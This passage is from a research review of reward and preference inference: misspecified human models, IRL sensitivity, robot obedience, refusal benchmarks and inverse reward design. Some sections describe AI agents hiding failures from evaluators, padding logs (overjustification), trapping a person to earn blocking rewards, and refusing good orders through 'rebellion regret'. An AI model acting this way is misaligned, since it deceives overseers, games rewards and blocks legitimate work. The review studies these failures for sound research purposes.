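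This reply shows that preference learning can still work in practice, but the main point holds. Somebody has to choose the assumption, and the behaviour it is used to interpret cannot show that it is wrong. Evans and colleagues used human judges as their standard, so they in effect adopted the judges' normative assumptions.

Asking the tea drinker what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is also behaviour. To use it, the program has to assume that people generally know what they want and say so truthfully.

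An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a strong hand and decides to call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that his hand is better. She calls in either case. If she were a computer program, her code might show which it was, because one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from her opponent's behaviour. But this works only if the observer knows what each variable stands for, and nobody knows that for a human brain.

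### An attempt to learn the biases

Shah and colleagues tested how much a program can learn with only a few such assumptions. They generated random maps of 14 by 14 squares, with a reward or penalty on seven squares of each map. They simulated an optimal demonstrator, a Naive one, a Sophisticated one, a myopic one, one that was overconfident about where its moves would take it and one that was underconfident, plus a noisy version of each of the six. The program had to infer both the rewards and how the demonstrator planned. It modelled the planning with a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates the repeated calculations of an ordinary planning algorithm.

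Every version of the program had 8,000 demonstrations, and the learning versions assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on every map. Shah and colleagues then measured what share of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards.

| What the program assumed about the demonstrator | Average share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
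| Unknown bias, but known rewards for 7,000 of the demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Unknown bias, but close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Unknown bias and nothing more | 2.6% |

To build in the assumption that demonstrators are close to optimal, they first trained the planner to imitate simulated optimal agents and then adjusted the planner and rewards together. Without this initial training, the average fell from 86.4 to 2.6 percent, yet the program became better at predicting what demonstrators would do. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4 percent of actions on new maps, compared with 63.6 percent with the initial training. So the version that predicted behaviour best had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, much as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It scored 2.6 percent for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that the rewards it inferred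 had little to do with any of them.

Shah and colleagues were cautious about the two versions that worked. When they replaced the network with an almost exact planner that assumed an optimal demonstrator, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose from under 90 percent with the learned planners to 98.1 percent. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

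The full results are more mixed. The exact planner beat both learned planners on every demonstrator without noise. It scored 96.1 percent on the Naive demonstrator, whose bias it ignored. Ignoring the bias did little harm in this task because a demonstrator who ends up on the best square reveals that square's location, whatever the route. But on the noisy Naive demonstrator, the exact planner scored 47.7 percent, while the planner that had learned from known rewards scored 98.5 percent. None of the demonstrators were people, and a person may not plan the same way from one task to the next.

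### The cost of a slightly wrong model

Any practical model of human choice will be somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that, for tasks with a continuous range of actions, a model can be arbitrarily close to a person's true behaviour and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

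In their example, a person has an unknown preference $\theta$ between 0 and 1. A $\theta$ near 0 means she likes low numbers, and a $\theta$ near 1 means she likes high numbers. If she picks 0.9, a program that assumes noisy rationality infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. But suppose people with $\theta$ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely as the noisy-rationality model predicts to pick a number within an interval a trillionth wide around 0.9. That interval still accounts for less than a tenth of a percent of their choices, so the model is almost exactly right about them. Yet the best explanation for her choice is a $\theta$ below 0.001, at the opposite end of the range from the program's answer.

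Hong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is likely to have a habit like that. They also proved that if the choice probabilities satisfy a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model, so halving the model error halves the limit on the reward error. Roughly, the condition requires that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because the chocolate got better. They found a simple navigation problem that violates this condition, even though the condition seems natural.

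Hong and colleagues then tested the relationship on three gridworlds and on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. For one test they recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted their assumed model of the player from near-optimal play towards the imitation, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell steadily.

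The test was easy partly because the program was built to assume that the player wanted to land on the pad, so it had to infer only where the pad was. It did not allow for an anti-rational player who wanted to miss the pad. The theory likewise assumes that a single reward fits the data best.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which wrong models are harmless even with unlimited data. Suppose the program assumes model $f$, but the person follows model $g$ and has true reward $R$. The program observes the behaviour $g(R)$ and infers a reward $R'$ for which $f(R') = g(R)$. The error is harmless if $R'$ always ranks policies in the same order as $R$.

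A mistake about the amount of noise passes this test because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. Mistakes about the form of the noise can also be harmless. As *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result, a noisy-rationality model leads to the right optimal policies only if the person takes the best action more often than any other. The smoker who wants to quit but smokes on 95 days out of 100 does not meet this condition.

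An all-or-nothing test cannot distinguish a slight error from a severe one, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the error. They objected to the squared distance that Hong and colleagues had used. If the reward for coffee is 0, rewards of 1 and 100 for tea express the same preference, but the squared distance between them is 9,801. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for tea are very close but express opposite preferences. Skalse and Abate instead used a distance that runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They concluded that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

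These findings conflict less than they seem to. Hong and colleagues showed that better models help when the program already knows roughly what the person is trying to do. Skalse and Abate allowed a much wider range of rewards and looked for guarantees. Their approach is closer to learning what someone values in general, and for that purpose their pessimism seems better founded.

### When uncertainty and mistakes help

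A rational person's choices can reveal little about her preferences. In an example from Chan, Critch and Dragan's *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie close to a hole. A rational person stays away whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer cannot tell which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows that she is an optimist can learn more from her than from a rational person, but an observer who assumes the wrong bias loses this advantage.

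Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, found something similar for decisions in which a person does not know the facts. One of their examples is an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. When the tests leave no doubt, every doctor makes the same choice, so only the doubtful cases show how a particular doctor weighs needless treatment against a missed heart attack.

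Let $t$ be the harm of treating someone who is well and $1-t$ the harm of failing to treat someone who is ill. If the probability of a heart attack is $q$, treating has an expected harm of $(1-q)t$ and not treating has an expected harm of $q(1-t)$. Treating is better when $q$ is greater than $t$, so the doctor's preference, $t$, is the probability at which she starts to treat. If she treats at 20 percent and above, she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

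The number of decisions an observer needs is proportional to $1/(\rho\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the precision required and $\rho$ is the density of cases near the threshold. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, finding the threshold to within 0.01 takes on the order of 100 decisions. If only a tenth as many cases fall near the threshold, the number is closer to 1,000. If none do, $\rho$ is zero and no number of decisions is enough. Laidlaw and Russell extended the analysis to some imperfect decision-makers, such as a doctor who ignores part of the evidence but makes the best use of the rest.

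They avoid the impossibility result by assuming that a correct decision is always better for the doctor than an incorrect one. This rules out a doctor who wants her patients to die, the medical counterpart of the anti-rational tea drinker. They also assume that the observer and the doctor both know the true probabilities. If the doctor considered a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, but her estimates were always half the true figure, she would start treating at a true probability of 40 percent. The observer would then conclude that she considers a missed heart attack only 1.5 times as bad.

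### Learning from examples with known rewards

Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to predict a person's reward directly from their behaviour, without modelling how the person plans. The training examples are behaviour for which the reward is already known. They prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, this does as well as any method could with the behaviour available.

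They tested it on simulated robot arms, using 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 examples of behaviour and 10,000 states labelled with their reward. In one experiment the robot had to pick up and place an object, but the examples showed an arm that only reached towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent when trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. In another experiment the arm always reached for the wrong place, in the extreme case a mirror image of the right one. The network could learn to undo this because the errors were consistent. The network also came close to the maximum for all twelve of Shah and colleagues' demonstrators.

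The mirrored arm is much like the anti-rational tea drinker, and the labels resolve the ambiguity. The method therefore needs correct labels, and later behaviour must come from the same distribution as the training examples. Both conditions were met here because the demonstrators were scripts and the rewards came from a simulator. For a smoker, somebody would have to decide whether to label her cigarettes as something she wants, which is the question the method was supposed to answer. Examples from tasks with obvious goals, such as reaching for a cup, would avoid that decision, but people's mistakes in those tasks may differ from their mistakes about smoking.

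The method also needs many labels for difficult tasks. When Schwarzer and colleagues reduced the training set to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each, performance on a version of the pick-and-place task fell from 78 percent to 2 percent. Where the labelled states did not cover the places a robot might later explore, the network sometimes inferred rewards the robot could hack.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

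False beliefs cause similar trouble when people judge a machine's behaviour instead of demonstrating their own. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a program infers a reward from people's comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues' program did from comparisons of video clips. RLHF usually assumes that the evaluators saw everything that mattered. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) examines what happens when they did not.

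In its examples, an agent carries out tasks on a user's computer, and the evaluator sees only a log of the output. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. Suppose half of its attempts fail, and the evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it would hide a failure. When she sees a clean log, she puts the chance of success at 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91 percent. An agent that hides every failure always produces a clean log, so she always puts its chance of success at 91 percent, though it fails half the time. If she considers hiding unlikely enough, training will teach the agent to hide its errors.

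An evaluator who is too suspicious doesn't trust a short log even when the task succeeded, so the agent learns to print a long one, which she would rather not read. The paper uses the term overjustification for cases like this, where the agent does something the evaluator likes less so that she won't underestimate its work.

A program could correct for either mistake if it were given the evaluator's beliefs about the agent, just as Evans and colleagues' program could interpret Beth's detour if it were told whether she thought the noodle shop was open. But ratings alone may not reveal those beliefs. A high rating for a clean log could come from someone who trusts the agent and cares only about success, or from someone who suspects it of hiding errors but likes short logs.

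## When a robot should follow an order

A person may order the wrong action, even though an order seems harder to misread than a choice or a rating because she says which action she wants. Milli and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. The idea of acting on what someone meant goes back at least to 1970, when Warren Teitelman described "Do What I Mean" software that corrected programmers' errors. Milli and colleagues modeled this idea to analyze what a robot gains by disobeying and what it loses when its assumptions about the person are wrong.

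### The supervision model

At each step, the person orders the robot to take an action, and the robot then chooses which action to take. They share a reward function that is linear in some features, but only the person knows the weights. The robot can learn about the weights from her orders, though some orders may be mistakes.

Milli and colleagues call this a supervision POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an MDP in which the agent cannot see part of the state, in this case the weights. The robot sees the current situation and order, and it remembers all the earlier ones. The person is noisily rational, and a higher value of the parameter β means more noise. Her order depends only on her weights and the current situation, so she never gives an order just to teach the robot something.

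Most of the analysis uses a simpler version, a repeated game in which each round brings a new situation that doesn't depend on the robot's earlier actions. An action is therefore worth only its immediate reward, and since the robot learns only from orders, it has no reason to experiment.

Two quantities describe the robot's behaviour in round $n$. If $o_n$ is the order and $a_n$ is the action the robot takes, its obedience is the probability that it does as it was told:

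$$\mathcal{O}_n = P(a_n = o_n)$$

Its autonomy advantage is the extra true reward it expects to earn over following the order:

$$\Delta_n = \mathbb{E}[R(a_n) - R(o_n)]$$

A blindly obedient robot has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of 0. A robot can have a positive advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

### Why the best robot sometimes disobeys

Suppose the yard's owner has a β of 1, and the robot assigns equal probability to the two earlier hypotheses about her. If she likes the dirt path, it is worth 1.5 to her and the grass is worth 0.4, so she orders the grass by mistake 25 percent of the time. If she is in a hurry, the dirt path is worth 0 and the grass is worth 0.4, so she orders the grass 60 percent of the time.

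She orders the robot to take the grass. There is now about a 71% chance that she is in a hurry and a 29% chance that she likes the dirt path, so the order was probably right. But the dirt path is still worth 0.29 × 1.5 = 0.44 on average, slightly more than the 0.4 for the grass. The robot should disobey, because it gains 1.1 if she likes the dirt path and loses only 0.4 if she is in a hurry.

Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal robot always reasons this way. With a linear reward, the robot only needs the posterior mean of the weights. Obeying is always one of its options, so almost by definition, the action with the highest expected reward can't be worse in expectation than obeying. But the robot calculates these expectations from its own prior and model of the person, and the guarantee holds only if both are right.

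The optimal robot is blindly obedient exactly when the person is rational. If she never makes mistakes, each order rules out every reward for which it would not be the best action. The current order is therefore best under all the remaining rewards, and so also on average. For the converse, suppose the optimal robot always obeys, so its advantage is always zero. Given enough orders, a robot whose prior includes the true weights will learn them, and its advantage will approach the largest one possible, which is the average reward lost through the person's mistakes. That loss must therefore be zero, so she makes no mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had linked deference to uncertainty and human rationality in the off-switch game, but they took the robot's uncertainty as given, whereas here it comes from the person's orders.

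The same limit holds for any method whose estimate of the weights converges to their true values. In the long run, a robot using such a method follows an order only when the ordered action is the best one.

A robot has more to gain from disobeying someone who makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to learn what that person wants. If the owner likes the dirt path, a robot that knows this gains 1.1 each time it ignores a mistaken order. That averages 0.27 per crossing if her β is 1, and 0.40 if it is 2, because she then gives the wrong order 37 percent of the time. But noisier orders are weaker evidence of what she likes. Starting from even odds, the robot would be 95 percent sure that she likes the dirt path after five orders in a row to take it if β is 1, and after nine if β is 2.

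### Maximum likelihood and the first order

Calculating a full posterior can take a lot of computation in a complex environment, so Milli and colleagues also studied simpler estimates. One, maximum likelihood, ignores the prior and picks the weights that make the orders seen so far most probable. In the yard, an order to cross the grass has a probability of 60 percent if the owner is in a hurry and 25 percent if she likes the dirt path. A maximum-likelihood robot therefore assumes she is in a hurry and obeys, whereas the optimal robot would disobey.

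The paper proves that this robot obeys any first order that some reward could justify. Suppose some set of weights makes the order the best available action. Multiplying those weights by a large number brings the probability that the person would give this order close to 1. A single order is therefore best explained by a very strong preference for exactly that action. Because the probability never reaches 1, it has no maximum unless the size of the weights is limited, so the proof sets a limit. If the limit is high enough, the estimated weights give the order a probability of more than one half, which makes it the most likely order. Under noisy rationality, the most likely order is also the best action according to those weights, so the robot obeys.

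A robot that uses either the posterior mean or the most probable set of weights under the posterior might disobey, because a strong prior can outweigh a single order. If either kind of robot would obey a first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would too.

Some orders call for an action that is not the single best choice under any reward. In the paper's example, three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, their rewards are $-(w_1+w_2)$, 0 and $w_1+w_2$. The third action is best if the sum of the weights is positive, the first if it is negative, and all three tie if it is zero. Because the middle action is never better than both of the others, a robot that acts on its estimate of the weights will not follow an order to take it.

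Such an order can still be sensible. Suppose the features are changes in a room's temperature and humidity. The first action lowers both, the second changes neither and the third raises both. Someone who is comfortable would order the second. But a linear reward can only represent a preference for more or less of a feature, so the robot would treat the order as a mistake.

The guarantee covers only the first order. As orders accumulate and conflict, no single set of weights can justify them all, and the robot begins to treat some of them as mistakes. Milli and colleagues simulated this with ten actions, ten features and a β of 2. They drew the weights from a standard normal distribution at the start of each episode and drew every action's features from the same distribution in each round. By a rough calculation, the simulated person gives the best of the ten orders about half the time. The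 maximum-likelihood robot's advantage was positive and rose to the maximum, while its obedience fell until it followed only the correct orders.

### Assuming the wrong amount of noise

The table shows what happens in the yard when the robot has the wrong value of β and the owner's first order is to cross the grass. Crossing the grass is worth 0.4 under either hypothesis.

| β the robot assumes | Average value of the dirt path after the order | Optimal robot | Maximum-likelihood robot |
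|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 | Obeys | Obeys |
| 1 | 0.44 | Disobeys | Obeys |
| 2 | 0.60 | Disobeys | Obeys |

The optimal robot's decision depends on β because β determines how much one order counts relative to the prior. The maximum-likelihood robot has no prior, and a wrong β changes only the scale of the weights it estimates. Skalse and Abate later counted this kind of mistake as harmless.

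Milli and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method equivalent to maximum likelihood with a β of 1, works well in practice. The result covers only the amount of noise, not the systematic errors that Evans and colleagues modelled. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational.

### Missing and extra features

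The robot may also have the wrong list of features that the person cares about. In the simulations, extra features made the maximum-likelihood robot more obedient than the correct list did, because each extra feature gives the robot another way to explain an order as deliberate. Its advantage stayed positive and still reached the maximum, because with enough orders the robot learns that the extra features have zero weight.

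Missing features made the robot less obedient, and its advantage over a robot that always obeys could become negative. Suppose the owner orders it across the grass whenever flowers have spread over the dirt path. A robot without a feature for flowers sees her choose grass over dirt and concludes that she likes grass. When she next orders it to take the dirt path, which is now clear, it may treat the order as a mistake and cross the grass, leaving her worse off than if it had obeyed. Milli and colleagues call this loss "rebellion regret", and they recommend erring on the side of too many features.

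The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for the first ten rounds. It then checks, for each of those orders, whether a maximum-likelihood robot that had received only that order would have followed it. If the list of features is right and few orders are ones that no reward could justify, the answer should nearly always be yes. If the answer is no too often, the robot stays obedient for good. Otherwise it starts acting on its own estimate. In the simulations, a robot with this test did better than the plain maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

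The test works best when the robot has few features. With only one feature, an action can be best only if it has the most or the least of that feature, so the robot can justify just two of the ten possible orders. But with nine or more features that vary independently, every one of ten actions is best under some set of weights. In the paper's simulation settings, a robot missing only one of the ten features could therefore justify every order and would always pass. Following the advice to add features also makes the test less effective, because a robot with many features can justify almost any order.

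### Noticing input that does not fit

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) looked for missing features in a more gradual way. Their robot infers the amount of noise together with the weights. If no weights it tries can explain a person's actions without a lot of noise, it concludes that she may care about something outside its model. The researchers fixed the overall size of the weights because small weights and noisy choices would otherwise look the same.

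In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for the efficiency of the movement and the cup's distance from the table and from a laptop. When people kept the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every set of weights.

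The method failed when the missing feature was correlated with a known one. From a different starting position, some of the movements that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. The robot inferred with confidence that the people who made those movements were protecting the laptop.

In a further study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. One version of the robot learned from every push, and another learned less from pushes it could not explain. When people corrected something the robot had no feature for, the second version ended up closer to the behaviour they had been asked to teach (p = 0.001). When the robot did have the feature, the two versions did not differ significantly. People also noticed less unwanted learning with the second version, but they did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they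 wanted. This is expected, since ignoring a push does not teach the robot the missing feature.

The two papers propose nearly opposite responses when a robot can't make sense of a person's input. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys, while Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could ignore the input and carry on, or that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask. Ignoring a push seems reasonable when the robot's original plan is harmless and the person can push again, but it seems much worse when the person is trying to prevent something the robot does not know is dangerous.

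Bobu and colleagues point out two limits. A robot with a rich enough set of possible rewards can explain almost any single input, so it may need a lot of varied input before it detects that a feature is missing. It also cannot tell whether the problem is its list of features or its noisy-rationality model. Low confidence could mean that the person cares about something not on the list, or that she is bad at moving the robot's arm.

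### Orders from a shorter list

An order also depends on which options the person was considering. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye and she never noticed the cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, paying more and getting fewer peanuts. Similarly, the owner of the yard might order the robot across the grass only because she has forgotten about the dirt path.

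Freedman and colleagues ran simulations on four maps of 20 by 20 squares, with patches of lava and a goal worth 2. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from a limited set, and the robot inferred her reward assuming she had a different set. They measured how much less true reward this robot earned than one that knew her real options.

| Was the best route open to the person? | How the robot's list differed from her real options | Average loss |
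|---|---|---|
| Yes | It left some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | It added some | −0.04 |
| Yes | It left some out and added others | −0.001 |
| No | It added some | 0.228 |
| No | It left some out and added others | 2.059 |

A negative loss means the mistake happened to help. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain, as long as she would choose the same route from either set. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected loss is zero when each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse.

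In the worst case, the person has only bad routes and picks the least bad. If the robot's list leaves out the even worse route she rejected and includes only better ones, her choice looks like the worst on the list. The robot then concludes that she wants a long walk through lava, the opposite of the truth. This can happen only under the conditions in the last row, where the largest loss was 24.7. The average of 2.059 is less reliable because it comes from 24 trials with a standard deviation of 6.4. The median loss was zero in every row, so most of these mistakes did no harm, but a few caused large losses.

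Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options because this makes the worst case less likely, which is similar to the obedience paper's advice about features. But they chose the sets of options at random in most of these trials, and people's blind spots are not random. In a separate test, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the robot's wrong assumption about which routes the person considered lowered its reward by 0.666.

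### When one misunderstanding affects the next step

In a repeated game, a robot that misunderstands a person loses one round, then starts the next in a new situation. Most tasks aren't like this. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) studied a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. The person wants one of two shapes, and the robot has to infer which from her moves.

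At one point, the first shape, which is the one she wants, needs a block at the side next. The second shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. A rational person building alone would always place a block at the side if she wanted the first shape, and would do so half the time if she wanted the second. Her placing a block at the side therefore doubles the odds of the first shape. If the robot gave that shape a probability of 0.3 beforehand, it now gives it 0.6/1.3, or 0.46, which is still below half, so it finishes the second shape. If she places her block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side and completes the same wrong shape.

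If the robot initially gives the right shape a probability below one third, she can't stop it from building the wrong one, even though she is perfectly rational. She cannot order the robot to place a block and can only hint through her own moves, so this result is consistent with Milli and colleagues' theorem about rational people. But it shows how much the theorem depends on her being able to say exactly what she wants in every round.

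The robot goes wrong because it interprets the person's moves as if she were working alone. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a certain class of tasks, a robot that expects her to choose moves partly to inform it can identify her goal after a single move. Milli and colleagues' model also leaves out this possibility, since the person in it never adapts her orders to what the robot believes.

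The obedience model also assumes that both sides see the same situation. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption for the off switch. In this game, an AI can always defer to a perfectly rational person who knows everything relevant, but it never needs to defer if it knows everything itself.

### Refusing orders because of danger

Much of the recent work on refusal concerns a robot that can see a danger the person cannot. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) is modeled on guide dogs, which refuse to lead their handlers into dangerous crossings. A leader proposes an action, and a follower either carries it out or blocks it. Each action reaches the goal, causes harm, or does neither. The leader can tell only which actions reach the goal, while the follower can tell all three kinds apart. The follower gains 1 for blocking a harmful action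 and loses 1 for blocking any other.

In a single step, the best follower blocks harmful actions and allows the rest. Over several steps, it can score higher by steering the person into what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of states from which no safe action leads to the goal. The person keeps proposing actions, some of them harmful, and the follower earns a point each time it blocks one. Nobody is hurt, but the person never reaches the goal. This resembles reward hacking, because the follower earns points from the danger it is supposed to prevent.

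Hornig and Mirsky argue that whenever the goal is reachable, the leader can avoid the trap by insisting on actions that lead to it. The follower then loses a point for every refusal and eventually obeys. They ran no experiments, and their proofs assume that the surroundings never change and that the follower always recognises danger. Their robot also has a simpler problem than Milli and colleagues' robot, because it doesn't have to work out what the person wants.

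Other proposals are less formal. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) breaks a justified refusal into five steps and describes what refusal might look like at five levels of autonomy. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) points out that machines make mistakes too, so people should not always accept a refusal. It adds that checking every command would make a machine less efficient.

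### A benchmark for refusals

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) presents the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, a simulation for training and testing robots that can refuse commands. The robot receives each command with a noisy estimate of its risk. It can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: without a reason, with a neutral explanation, with an explanation that expresses concern, or with an explanation and a safer suggestion. The simulated user's trust and mood change with the robot's behaviour. The robot's reward combines task progress, safety and these social effects.

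They trained four agents with versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One used the basic version, one had a memory of earlier steps, one had an action mask that stopped it from complying when the risk was high, and one was trained with a limit on safety violations. They tested the agents on the four types of user seen in training and on three new types with added disturbances, such as noisier risk estimates. The table shows the percentage of risky commands that each agent carried out and that caused harm.

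| Agent | Harm, familiar users | Harm, stress test | Refusals per episode, familiar users | Refusals per episode, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.7% | 9.9% | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| With memory | 1.9% | 11.4% | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| With an action mask | 1.3% | 8.3% | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| With a limit on violations | 1.5% | 8.9% | 16.9 | 30.1 |

For comparison, a robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2 percent of risky commands, and one that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold caused harm on 25.8 percent. The trained agents were much safer than either. But all four caused several times as much harm in the stress test as with familiar users, even though they refused far more often.

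Kuzmenko and Shvai write in their abstract that action masking "eliminates unsafe compliance", but their own figures of 1.3 and 8.3 percent contradict this. The measure is also lenient, because it leaves out risky commands that the agent carried out without anything going wrong.

The basic agent did much better when it could do more than comply or refuse. Removing clarification and alternatives raised harm with familiar users from 1.7 to 5.0 percent. It also lowered the agent's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and here measures how well its refusals matched the cases where refusing was justified, from 0.81 to 0.46. Each request for clarification halves the noise in the agent's estimate of the risk. Milli and colleagues' robot cannot ask for clarification and can only obey or do something else.

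The social part of the simulation draws on a study of 54 people with an average age of 22, most of them in Ukraine. They read ten short scenarios in which someone gave a robot a dangerous order, such as lifting a crate above its rated capacity. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust in the robot was 2.84 when it complied, 6.11 when it refused with concern, and 6.20 when it refused and suggested something safer.

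These ratings show that people approve of refusals when an order is clearly risky. Every scenario involved such an order, so the study did not measure how people react when a robot refuses a good one. Milli and colleagues' robot makes this mistake when it is missing a feature, and refusing good orders is also the mistake most likely to make people stop trusting a robot that is allowed to refuse.

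## Treating a written reward function as evidence

A written reward function applies to every situation a robot meets, including ones the designer never considered, whereas a choice or an order is about one situation. In an abstract for their conference talk, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a designer who has clean roads in mind and writes a reward function that makes a car drive well on them but too fast on snowy ones. In the paper, an engineer called Alice wants her robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight into it.

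Alice could try to penalise every hazard in advance, but she would have to think of them all. The robot could instead treat her reward function as evidence and interpret it in light of the environment she wrote it for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that the others aren't, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

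### The reward design problem and its inverse

The model builds on a 2010 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, who defined the reward design problem. It has four parts:

- the true reward $r^*$
- a world model $\tilde M$, which is an MDP without a reward function and describes where the designer expects the robot to work
- a set $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of proxy rewards she could write down
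- an agent model $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)$, which gives the probability of each route the robot might take in $\tilde M$ if she gives it the proxy $\tilde r$

The designer's task is to choose a proxy that makes the robot's behaviour in $\tilde M$ score well on the true reward. Singh and his colleagues were interested in the robot's limits, since a robot that plans badly may do better with a proxy that differs from the true reward. In the 2017 paper, the proxy differs because the designer makes mistakes.

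Inverse reward design is the reverse problem, in which the robot has to infer which of a set of possible true rewards the designer had in mind. It knows the proxy she wrote, the other proxies she could have written, the world model and the agent model.

The robot therefore needs to know which environment the designer was thinking of. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell described two ways to understand this. It could be the environment where the designer tested the robot, adjusting the reward until the robot behaved well, or the one she pictured while writing the reward, which the robot would have to estimate. The first is much easier to obtain, and the experiments use it.

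### The likelihood of a proxy

The central assumption is that a designer is likely to write a proxy to the extent that it leads to truly good behaviour in the training environment. With linear rewards, let $\tilde w$ be the weights of the proxy and $w^*$ the true weights. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts of the routes that a robot with the proxy would take in $\tilde M$. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto e^{\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi}$$

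This model again treats the designer as noisily rational, with a higher β meaning a better designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume the designer expects the robot to be noisily rational too when it follows its proxy reward.

Suppose the owner of the yard writes the reward function, with a β of 1, and can choose between two proxies. One sends the robot along the dirt path and the other across the grass. For simplicity, assume that the robot always takes the best route under its proxy. In the model, a proxy's probability depends only on the behaviour it produces, so the probabilities are the same as when she crossed the yard herself. Starting from even odds, a robot that receives the dirt-path proxy should again be 65 percent sure that she likes the dirt path.

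### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

By Bayes' rule, the posterior for a candidate true reward with weights $w$ is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi_v}\, dv$$

Here $v$ runs over all the proxies the designer could have written, and $\tilde\phi_v$ is the behaviour each would produce. The normalising constant $\tilde Z(w)$ makes the probabilities of these proxies add up to one.

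A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the integral should run over true rewards instead. Bayes' rule does involve a sum over true rewards, but that sum is the same for every candidate, so the robot can leave it out and rescale at the end. $\tilde Z(w)$ differs between candidates and has to stay in. Suppose that under a third hypothesis, the owner values each route across the yard 5 points more than under the first. She would choose between the proxies as before, but without $\tilde Z(w)$, the third hypothesis would look $e^5$, or about 148, times as likely as the first, only because it assigns more reward to everything.

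The likelihood's normalising constant can rarely be calculated exactly, because there are usually infinitely many proxies and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out what behaviour each one produces. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable, since neither this constant nor the one in Bayes' rule can be computed directly.

The robot's conclusion also depends on which proxies are on the list. Suppose the owner could also have written a third proxy that doubles all the weights of the first and sends the robot along the same dirt path. Receiving the first proxy would then make the robot only 60 percent sure that she likes the dirt path, down from 65. This resembles Freedman and colleagues' problem of not knowing which options a person considered, but here the options are reward functions.

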